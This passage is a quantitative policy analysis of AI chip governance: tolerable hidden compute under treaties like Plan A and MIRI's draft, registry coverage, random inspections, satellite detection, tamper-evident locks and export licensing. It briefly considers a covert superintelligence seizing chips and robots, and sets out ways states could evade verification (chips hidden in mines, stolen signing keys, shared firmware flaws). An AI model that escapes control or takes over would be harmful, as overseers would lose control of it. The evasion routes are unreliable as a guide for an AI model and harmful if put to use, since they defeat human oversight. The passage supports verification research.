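A radically more efficient algorithm could make hidden chips more dangerous. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post points out that 1.5 million H100e can perform millions of times 10^15 operations a second, and that by one estimate a human brain needs only 10^15. With an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the hidden chips could run the equivalent of more than a million people, and the slowdown from limited compute would matter much less.

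### Leaked algorithms and stolen models

The calculation so far counts only the covert project's own progress, but the project could also copy some from the legal projects. Plan A makes copying easier by publishing nearly all research, so that outside experts can check each company's safety claims. Plan A accepts this leak because it intends most legal progress to come from building more data centres, which a covert project can't gain by copying research.

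According to one estimate, if nearly all research were public, a covert project would get about two-thirds of the progress in algorithms and data, plus about a tenth of the progress from larger training runs through stolen model weights. If each source accounts for half of all progress, the covert project would get 38% of the total. Showing the research only to selected, isolated auditors would cut this to 24%, and trying to keep nearly everything secret would cut it to 7%. The last option would leave the public with almost no information on whether the legal projects are safe.

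Stealing a model shortens the breakout time because the project can skip the early stages. In one account of an unrestricted race, only about three months separate an AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence. A project that stole such an AI and had 500,000 H100e would work at 1/62 of that speed, so the remaining stage would take about 15 years. With 3 million H100e, it would take less than four years.

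Leaked algorithms make each hidden chip more useful. If each chip does the work that ten did before, 500,000 chips are equivalent to 5 million, or one-twentieth of the original 100 million, and the slowdown falls from a factor of 62 to about 10.

### From breakout time to a tolerable amount

The sixfold rule can be turned round to give the amount of hidden compute that a treaty of this kind could tolerate:

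$$U^* = A\left(\frac{\tau}{T_d+T_r}\right)^{1/k}$$

$A$ is the research compute of an unrestricted race, here 100 million H100e, and $\tau$ is how long the remaining work would take with that much. The exponent $k$ is the logarithm of the slowdown per factor of ten, so it is 0.78 for a sixfold slowdown and 0.54 for one of 3.5. Assume, as above, that inspectors need two years to find a covert project and the other parties need one more to stop it:

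| What the covert project has obtained | Tolerable hidden stock, sixfold rule | Tolerable hidden stock, 3.5-fold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from outside | 24 million H100e | 13 million H100e |
| A stolen model three months from superintelligence | 4 million | 1 million |
| The same model, plus algorithms that make each chip ten times as useful | 400,000 | 100,000 |

In the top row, the tolerable number of hidden chips is higher than the number sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In the middle row, the pessimistic figure equals the median estimate of what China could hide. In the bottom row, even the fairly small project in the scenario is too large. These numbers rest on one team's guesses about something nobody has observed, so they should not go into a treaty. The differences between the rows are still informative, because losing one advanced model lowers the tolerance by a factor of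 6 to 13. Parties that guard their models well can therefore tolerate missing many more chips.

This also helps explain why the authors still worry about covert projects, even though the slowdown would stretch the work over decades. One author estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the legal ones or comes close enough to force them to react. That estimate includes cases where the search goes badly, models leak or the rule turns out to be wrong. The diversion estimates also describe only the start of the deal, and inspectors would keep looking after that. The authors expect that by 2040 better verification and reliable lie detectors would let everyone be very confident that no covert project exists.

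### When a party quits openly

The same author thinks the deal is more likely to break down openly than to be undermined by a successful covert project. A colleague puts the chance that it breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years at about 50%, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. The author thinks the outcome would be slightly better after an open breakdown than after a successful covert project, but not by enough to offset the breakdown's higher probability.

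The historical record is consistent with such a high estimate. Alexander notes that the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine ended them, while the Iran deal "barely made it two years". An AI deal would impose heavier burdens than either, so the record of earlier agreements may well be too encouraging.

Plan A makes open breakout more dangerous because it lets the legal stock of chips grow. Hamamoto reports that the stock reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034, about 3,000 times what the world had bought by the end of 2025. China's agreed share is 20%, or 12 billion. If China quit and put 1% of its share into unrestricted research, it would have 120 million H100e for that research, more than the whole world devotes to AI research at the start of 2029 in the scenario. Its models would also be much closer to superintelligence. Breakout might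 take months or less, and the other parties would have the same opportunity and a strong reason to use it.

Tom Davidson, one of the plan's critics, calls this compute "dry tinder". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses, lists Curt Tigges among others who share this concern. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it couldn't defend them against China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side would blow up its own chips before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves, agreed in advance and roughly proportional to what each had before the deal.

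The length of an open breakout would depend on the reserve. By the sixfold rule, a reserve of 10 million H100e would stretch a one-year intelligence explosion to six years, though a party that had kept its best models would need less time. All of this fails if a party manages to keep its large data centres. It might disarm the explosives, or bet that its rival won't risk a war over a data centre in Mongolia. Strong enough locks on the declared chips could help by making the chips useless to a party that leaves the agreement.

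The proposal also faces political objections. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* objects that it includes no procedure for settling a disagreement before one side destroys the other's most valuable property, and asks whether the proposal's authors want a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Parties to the nuclear treaties discussed earlier could argue for years over ambiguous evidence because nobody had to decide within days whether to blow something up. Another critic, Kyle Corbitt, doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres whose main attraction is that the United States could easily seize them.

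### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably end in human extinction, would stop frontier development altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the text of a treaty led by the United States and China. It has three numerical limits:

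| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100e | Only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that can go unmonitored, cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and about five years to reach 10^24, the threshold for a ban. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore fits the limits on training runs reasonably well.

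A state with the 500,000 hidden H100e in the Plan A scenario could break the ban by performing 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half. If the parties wanted a year's warning before anyone completed a banned run, as the United States wanted with Iran, the hidden stock could be no larger than about 80 H100e. That equals five of the groups of chips the draft leaves unmonitored, and no inspectorate could find every stock of that size.

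The treaty doesn't need to meet this standard, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is a violation but not yet a breakout. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Models above the limit already exist, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and none is a superintelligence. A covert project that passed the limit would still need time to build one, and the other parties could use that time to find the project. The draft treaty also restricts research on better algorithms, which would otherwise shorten that time every year.

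Scher and colleagues admit that open breakout is a weakness of their plan, which stops large training runs but leaves existing chips in service. A country that decided to ignore the treaty might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the parties had scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and Scher and colleagues hope that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

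### Should declared compute grow or shrink?

The two plans disagree about what makes a hidden stock of chips dangerous. The AI Futures Project puts great weight on the stock's size relative to the legal frontier. Scher and colleagues write that risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not just from their share of the total.

Consider 100,000 hidden H100e under three policies. For comparison, China's share is 20% of declared compute in each case:

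| Policy on declared chips | Hidden chips compared with declared chips | China's declared chips (H100e) | Open breakout by China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the stock grow to 60 billion | 1 in 600,000 | 12 billion | Months or less, unless the chips are destroyed |
| Freeze it at 200 million | 1 in 2,000 | 40 million | About 2 years by the sixfold rule |
| Scrap the chips and the factories | Possibly the largest stock in the world | Almost none | 10–20 years |

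The 10–20 year figure in the bottom row comes from a participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, the chip factories and the lithography machines that print the most advanced designs. The participant expected governments to be much better at controlling such large physical objects than at deciding which algorithms are too dangerous to publish.

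A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that covert projects would become more dangerous. When the legal frontier is large, 100,000 hidden chips bring little strategic advantage. If the rest of the world has not advanced its AI since 2030, the same chips might be enough to gain one by 2040. By then, the covert team could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

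Under the sixfold rule, the size of the slowdown depends heavily on that progress. With the algorithms of 2029, a project with 100,000 chips would take more than 200 times as long as an unrestricted race to go through an intelligence explosion. With algorithms ten times better, it would take 36 times as long, and with algorithms a hundred times better, only six times as long. No one knows whether a few hundred secret researchers with few chips could improve their algorithms a hundredfold in ten years. In the scenario's sketch of a halt, talent drains away and research slows to a tenth of its former speed or less.

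The participant also argued that hidden chips would wear out in about five years and could not be replaced in a world with no chip factories. Spies would probably find the project (the participant put the chance above 70%), and governments that had just blown up their own factories would not hesitate to bomb someone else's secret data centre. A covert superintelligence would also have less to take over. Under Plan A, it could try to seize a few per cent of a vast stock of chips and robots. In a world with few of either, it would have to build an industry from scratch, which people would notice.

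The dispute is partly about what each party fears. If a government mainly fears that a rival will dominate it, its own large legal AI sector is a defence, and it can tolerate a hidden project thousands of times smaller. That defence is weaker against a superintelligence that nobody controls. If a covert project can build one, having much more compute elsewhere helps only if the legally developed AI systems are good enough to detect or contain it. MIRI is mainly worried about this second danger, so it makes sense for it to count hidden chips rather than their share of total compute.

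The rest depends on how long an agreement can last. Plan A is sympathetic to an indefinite halt and says it might be the better plan, but expects that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Safety research would have advanced less in the meantime, because researchers would have had no better models to study. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in the survey of responses, doubts that Plan A would work as written and thinks that trying it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to switch to a halt.

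That switch would be much easier before the build-out than after it. Parties that freeze their declared chips at 200 million can agree to add more once they have tested the means of destroying or disabling the chips. If they had already built 60 billion, they would have to scrap nearly all of them to get back to 200 million, probably after they had stopped trusting each other.

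## What share of all chips must be covered

The tolerances worked out so far are amounts of compute, ranging from a few thousand H100e to several million. To plan a registry or an inspection programme, a government also needs to know what share of all chips it must reach. Suppose $S$ is the total stock, $c$ is coverage, and the system controls every covered chip perfectly. Only uncovered chips can then escape, so

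$$(1-c)S \le U^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \ge 1-\frac{U^*}{S}$$

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world stock at 20.2 million H100e. A rule that tolerates 100,000 hidden H100e must therefore cover at least 99.5% of the stock, and one that tolerates only 10,000 must cover at least 99.95%. For scale, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

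These percentages are minimums, because owners will defeat the controls on some covered chips. At 99.7% coverage, about 60,000 H100e are uncovered. A tolerance of 100,000 H100e then leaves room for owners to defeat the controls on another 40,000, or about one covered chip in 500.

### What counts as the whole stock

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but the figure is probably in H100e. They took it from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which measures capacity in that unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips is similar, so the choice of unit hardly changes the total. It matters more for the hidden chips, which may be newer and more powerful than average. If they were like the ones missing at Megaspeed, 45,000 of them would be enough to reach a tolerance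 of 100,000 H100e.

The 20.2 million figure is also a year old. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 55 million H100e by now. At that size, the required coverage would rise to 99.8% for a tolerance of 100,000 H100e and 99.98% for 10,000. The calculations below mostly use 20.2 million because the detailed ownership figures are for the end of 2025.

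Only 12 to 16 million of those H100e were in operation on that date, but a verifier should also count the rest, because chips awaiting installation are easier to divert than working servers.

The required coverage looks easier to reach when it is measured against a smaller stock of chips. If China has about 2 million H100e, inspectors would have to miss 5% of its stock for 100,000 to stay hidden. But a verifier who checks only China's chips has to be sure that no more are arriving from elsewhere.

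Phones and home computers can be left out of the total. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, more than any government could use secretly. Gaming chips are a harder case, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave for further research.

Nobody outside the industry knows $S$ precisely enough to confirm 99.5% coverage. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend about 1.5-fold on either side of the median. The data also cover only the five largest designers and do not subtract retired chips. A 1% error in the total is 202,000 H100e, twice the tolerance. Manufacturers' delivery records would reduce the error considerably.

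Scrapped chips would still be a problem. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year in heavy data-centre use. If owners discarded 5% of 20.2 million chips a year, about a million would leave the register legitimately. A state that falsely reported another 100,000 as scrap would raise that figure by only a tenth. Cochran's plant operator could similarly hide plutonium in measurement error. The problem is easier to fix for chips, because owners can hand in the failed ones.

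### Chips sold before the rules

Hardly any chips in service have a mechanism that a treaty could rely on. If manufacturers built one into every new chip, the covered share would rise quickly, but the number of uncovered chips would stay the same. If old chips totaling 20 million H100e remained in use alongside 2 billion H100e of perfectly controlled new ones, coverage would be 99%, but the owners of the old chips could still complete every training run they could before.

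Rules that apply only to new chips can't meet a tolerance of 100,000 chips within any useful period, because old chips wear out too slowly. Epoch AI thinks many of the chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. If a fifth of the surviving old chips failed each year, it would take about 24 years for 20.2 million to fall to 100,000.

A government can cover old chips without modifying them by putting them in monitored buildings. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, based on the MIRI draft, inspectors have continuous physical access to every chip and track its activity with cameras and external measurements of power and network use. If inspectors can't verify what a chip is doing, they switch it off and keep checking that it stays off.

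In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think inspectors could retrofit some network taps and power sensors to existing chips. But the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip, and relying on the chips' own security features might require replacing insecure chips.

These measures work only on chips that someone has declared or found. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A seeks declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. The remaining 1% of the scenario's 200 million H100e would be about 2 million H100e. Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations.

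An exporting government has some leverage over old chips because their owners usually want new ones. CNAS (2025) suggested requiring owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China as a condition of importing chips. This would do little about a front company that has already bought all it needs.

### Random inspections

A registry lists where chips should be, and inspectors have to check whether they are there. Under the 2023 CNAS proposal, the Commerce Department would choose chips at random by serial number every two weeks. Their owners would have a short time to mail them to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world. Staff would check the serial number, look for tampering and use the package receipt to confirm where the chip came from. An owner who had sold the chip to China would have nothing to send, or would struggle to get it back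 in time.

To have a probability $p$ of drawing at least one missing chip when $N$ of $S$ are missing, the department needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-N/S)}$$

inspections. CNAS's example is a stock of 1 million chips with 10,000 missing. Each draw then has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is where it should be. The chance that 229 draws in a row do so is 0.99^229, or about 10%, so 229 inspections give 90% confidence.

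| Registered chips | Missing chips to detect | Inspections for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 |
| 20.2 million | 10,000 | 4,650 |
| 20.2 million | 100,000 | 464 |
| 55 million | 10,000 | 12,700 |
| 55 million | 100,000 | 1,270 |

Inspections would cost very little compared with the value of the chips. With 20.2 million chips, detecting 10,000 missing ones within any six months would take about 9,300 inspections a year. At CNAS's figures of $200 per inspection and $10.8 million in fixed costs, the total would be less than $13 million a year.

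The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, one at a time. Checking every chip in a data centre is a much weaker test. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, and one site has sold all of its 10,000. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have to visit 90 of them for 90% confidence of detecting the sale, and would check up to 900,000 chips instead of 229.

It also assumes that owners can't fake an inspection. If they could pass off a counterfeit or retrieve the real chip in time in half of all cases, the number of inspections needed would double from 4,650 to 9,300. If they could always do so, no number of inspections would be enough.

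The registry must also be accurate. If 10,000 of 20.2 million chips are missing, 4,650 inspections will detect two or three of these absences on average. But if owners have scrapped or resold 1% of all registered chips without reporting it, the same inspections will also flag about 46 chips that are absent for innocent reasons. Investigators would then have to work through nearly 50 cases to find the two or three that matter.

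The most important assumption is that the registry is complete. Inspectors draw serial numbers from a list, so they can never select an unlisted chip, however many inspections they carry out. If 19.2 million chips were registered and a million were not, inspectors could carry out 4,650 perfect inspections, find every chip they checked in place, and conclude with about 90% confidence that fewer than 10,000 registered chips were missing, but they would have learned nothing about the million unregistered chips. Shavit's inspections, described earlier, have the same limitation because they also start from a list of the chips each owner has.

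Governments can compile a complete list of new chips at the factory because production is concentrated. For example, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chips from fabrication to installation would be technically sufficient to keep new ones inside the system. For chips already sold, someone has to reconstruct the list from sales records and then look for whatever is missing.

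### What sales records can trace

Most of the world's AI chips have well-known owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies that Epoch AI did not list separately, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners.

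Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. With that many chips untraced, records alone could currently establish about 95% coverage at best.

Even that is optimistic, because knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is, as Nvidia found at Megaspeed. Epoch AI does not track which countries companies keep their chips in, and its ownership figures come from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

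Trade records show only some of the chips that are diverted. The documented cases of diversion to China add up to less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. C4ADS identified 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the price of the Supermicro servers, that sum would buy roughly 750 H100e.

### Finding undeclared sites

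The alternative to tracking chips is to look for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI has used satellite images and permits to map 96 large AI data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The three with the most compute need between 0.8 and 1.3 kilowatts per H100e. At those rates, the 96 sites could hold 12 to 19 million H100e, perhaps a fifth to a third of today's stock. Epoch AI was looking for the biggest sites, and most of their owners do not try to hide them.

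Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites above about 10,000 H100e, which draw around 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if they are not concealed. The best clue is the cooling equipment, because a site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning.

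The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are very weak evidence about small sites, because a classifier that found half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

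Power records become less useful at about the same size. Data centres draw a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Worldwide, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and far more ordinary businesses that use as much electricity.

Concealment makes this harder. An owner can generate electricity on site, so no utility has a record of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that some aircraft carriers have reactors of that scale, so a state might be able to power them covertly. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they don't rule out hiding one, and they say active concealment has not been studied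 enough.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100e would need 75–100 sealed pods on the seabed, covering up to nine hectares and drawing 150–200 megawatts. At a depth of 35 metres, currents would usually disperse the heat before satellites could detect it. A listening device would probably have to be within 5–20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the transformers, which would put it inside the state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

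Inspectors would have a much better chance of detecting a site during construction, because only about 20–30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and satellites can track those ships. But this check would miss a site completed before monitoring began.

Maintenance would be the owner's biggest problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s was interrupted about every three hours. At the same failure rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop roughly every half hour, and technicians would have to make many of the repairs by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide the chips in a mine, and easier still to disguise the site as an ordinary factory, where deliveries and staff attract no attention.

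A cheat could also split 100,000 H100e among 20 sites of 5,000, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. One discovery may be enough to expose a treaty violation, although the other 95,000 H100e would still be hidden.

### Combining the layers

No single method is good enough, so verification proposals combine several. If the methods fail independently, the chance that a project escapes all of them is the product of the chances that it escapes each one:

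$$P(\text{missed}) = \prod_i (1-d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the chance that method $i$ finds the project. Suppose that supply-chain records have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden project, chip inspections 30%, satellite images 40%, power data 30% and whistleblowers 40%. These figures are invented, and none of them is impressive. Together they would leave the project only a 9% chance of escaping, which is good enough for a target of 90%.

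Combining methods also reduces false alarms. If satellite images flag one innocent building in 100 and power data independently flag one in 100, both will flag only one in 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these two methods as independent because a building that looks normal from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity.

The multiplication fails when one trick defeats several methods. A state might buy chips before the registry existed, install them in a mine and power them with its own generator. Inspectors would then find no sign of the project through records, inspections, images or power data, leaving only the 40% chance that a whistleblower would expose it. If a quarter of cheats could do this, the average chance of detection would fall from 91% to 78%. But a state chooses its method after studying the inspectors, so treaty negotiators should assume that the chance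 of detection is only 40%.

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. The first three layers rely on equipment in or attached to the chips, so they are of little use for finding a site the inspectors don't know about. The other three depend largely on people, and can fail together if a secret project employs a small and loyal team. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie.

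To estimate the real chance of detection, a verifier should therefore list the ways a competent state could hide chips and calculate the product separately for each, using only the detection methods that would still work against it. The verifier should then compare the lowest result with the assurance target. A new method improves that result only if it works against the best hiding place. For example, better satellite images would not help find chips hidden in a mine, but a larger reward for whistleblowers might.

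### Coverage for each objective

The coverage formula assumes that every uncovered chip ends up in forbidden use. On that assumption, the tolerances from the earlier sections require the following:

| Objective | Tolerable amount (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, lead of 5 to 1 | 2 million | 20.2 million | 90% |
| Export controls, lead of 10 to 1 | 500,000 | 20.2 million | 97.5% |
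| Licensing, 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 20.2 million | 99.84% |
| Licensing, 10^26 FLOP by a patient, efficient developer | 3,200 | 20.2 million | 99.98% |
| Treaty, rival has stolen an advanced model | 4 million | 200 million | 98% |
| Treaty, rival also has much better algorithms | 400,000 | 200 million | 99.8% |

Export controls can work with lower coverage than the table suggests, because most uncovered chips never go to China. If none of the smuggled chips came from the five largest owners, smugglers took about one in nine of the chips those companies didn't own. At that rate, a tolerance of 500,000 H100e would allow about 4.4 million H100e to go uncovered, which corresponds to 78% coverage.

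The five companies' 71% would provide most of the 78%, and the exporting government could concentrate on brokers and new cloud companies in the countries where diversion is common. CNAS similarly suggested inspecting trusted cloud providers less often. But smugglers would move to whichever buyers remained uncovered, so a government that relied on 78% would have to keep checking that the leak had not grown.

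For domestic licensing, 90% coverage could be enough if the uncovered chips were scattered among unconnected owners, but even 99.8% could be too little if one developer controlled all the uncovered chips. The regulator therefore needs a nearly complete register of everyone who controls more than about 3,000 H100e, and can largely ignore smaller owners. A cluster of that size draws only 3 or 4 megawatts, so satellites may well miss it. However, a domestic regulator can demand sales, electricity and cloud records.

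A treaty must account for the table's worst case, because a state can order its companies to pool their uncovered chips. Plan A's 99% coverage would leave 2 million H100e uncovered in a world with 200 million. That is half the tolerable amount if the rival has only stolen a model, but five times the tolerable amount if it also has the better algorithms. Under the more pessimistic 3.5-fold rule, the tolerable amount in the second case falls to 100,000 H100e, and the required coverage rises to 99.95%.

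The register would then have to account for all but one chip in 2,000. If 5% of chips failed each year, owners would scrap 100 times as many as the register could miss, so inspectors would need to confirm the destruction of old chips as carefully as the production of new ones.

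## How hard the chips must be to tamper with

Suppose a rule can tolerate owners defeating the controls on 40,000 covered H100e, as in the example with 99.7% coverage. Engineers could meet that target with a lock that takes a skilled team a week to open, provided each further chip takes the team another week. Even a much stronger lock could miss the target if the secret that opened one chip also opened all the others.

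### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance increases the time, money and skill an attack takes. Tamper evidence lets an inspector find traces of an attack quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't stop the attack. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to an attack, such as erasing the chip's secret keys or destroying the chip. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to defeat, so the same chip could be tamper-proof if a university holds it but not if a government does.

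Tamper evidence is the cheapest kind of protection to add. Data centres already have cameras, and inspectors can put seals on existing servers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests casting a device's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors record the pattern, and an attacker who opened the resin would struggle to put every particle back in place. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it would be difficult to defeat the tamper evidence on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

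Tamper response needs more hardware. In a typical design, the chip sits in an enclosure with a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Battery-powered sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, and any break triggers the response. The enclosure might send a damaging voltage through the chip or blow thousands of tiny fuses inside it. Companies have sold these enclosures for decades to protect processors that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM model.

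AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool it. Very fast data cables have to pass through too. Sealing the chips in also makes repairs difficult. If 5% of chips fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 will lose three or four annually, and its owner must either install spares in advance or do without the failed chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

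Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would readily spend at most about 1–2% of a data centre's cost on such protection, or 5% if regulation required it. At $18,000 per H100e, 1% of the cost of 20 million H100e is $3.6 billion. The random inspections described earlier would cost less than $13 million a year, so a government has good reason not to require tamper response where seals and inspections would be enough.

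Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough to verify what chips have done. But a promise about future use needs tamper response, because the owner could otherwise break the lock openly and keep using the chips. Tamper evidence works only if the owner can't exceed the tolerable amount of computation between breaking the seal and being stopped.

### Disabling smuggled chips

An exporting government can't inspect a chip that has reached Shenzhen, so a broken seal won't help it, and it needs the chip to stop working. The simplest proposal is the expiring operating licence described earlier. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a version called offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

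A licence in this design is a small file containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, signed with the regulator's private key. The chip checks the signature and records the serial number so nobody can use the licence twice. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which last about six days on an H100. Unlike a location check, a licence therefore still works on a chip that a smuggler has disconnected.

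Petrie concluded from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already has the necessary features. The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, it can block a return to older versions, and it has some memory that the owner can't easily rewrite. Petrie thought a robust version would take around six months to develop, but Nvidia has not adopted the idea.

If smugglers divert $D$ chips a year and the government can tolerate $U^*$ working ones, the lock must disable at least this share:

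$$q \ge 1-\frac{U^*}{D}$$

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, with an average power of about 1.7 H100e each. If 10,000 working chips are tolerable, the lock must disable 96.4% of them. If only 100 are tolerable, it must disable 99.96%. The three aims of export controls give an even wider range, assuming that chips last five years and ignoring those already in China:

| Purpose | Working smuggled chips tolerated per year | Share the lock must disable |
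|---|---|---|
| Preserve a lead of 5 to 1 | 233,000 | 17% |
| Preserve a lead of 10 to 1 | 58,000 | 79% |
| Allow smugglers no more than one large cluster a year | 10,000 | 96.4% |
| Keep the smuggled stock too small for a run like Grok 4's | 2,300 | 99.2% |
| Meet CNAS's 2023 ideal | 100 | 99.96% |

A lock that failed on one chip in five would be good enough for a lead of 10 to 1, but meeting the CNAS ideal would require one that failed on no more than one in 2,800. Chips made before the lock existed also count as failures, so if more than one smuggled chip in 28 were that old, the 10,000 target would be missed even if the lock worked perfectly on the rest.

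These rates are based on smugglers continuing to divert 280,000 chips a year. They would probably divert fewer, because few buyers will pay double for a chip that is likely to stop working within a week. A lock that disabled 90% of smuggled chips might therefore reduce the number that work by more than 90%.

### One chip at a time, or every chip at once

The cost of unlocking $N$ chips is roughly

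$$K(N) = F + cN$$

where $F$ is the cost of working out an attack and $c$ is the cost of repeating it on each chip. A physical attack usually has a high $c$, because someone has to open each chip with expensive equipment and may ruin some of them. If all chips of a model share a flaw, $F$ may be very high but $c$ is close to zero.

A shared failure can come from firmware, a stolen key or the factory. Petrie points out that if the manufacturer signs and releases one faulty firmware version, smugglers can exploit it indefinitely on any chip that hasn't had a later update. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could issue valid licences for every chip in the world. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the most serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run.

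In one design that Petrie and Aarne discuss, breaking the enclosure destroys the key needed to decrypt the chip's firmware. But an attacker who obtained a decrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it to get every disabled chip of that model working again.

An average disabling rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose two locks each disable 96.5% of smuggled chips on average. With the first, each chip has an independent 3.5% chance of being unlocked, so about 9,800 of the 280,000 will work, and the number will almost never be off by more than a few hundred. With the second, there is a 3.5% chance that somebody finds a flaw shared by all the chips, so either none or all 280,000 will work. Both locks meet a target of at most 10,000 working chips with 90% confidence, but a single flaw in the second could suddenly defeat the whole policy.

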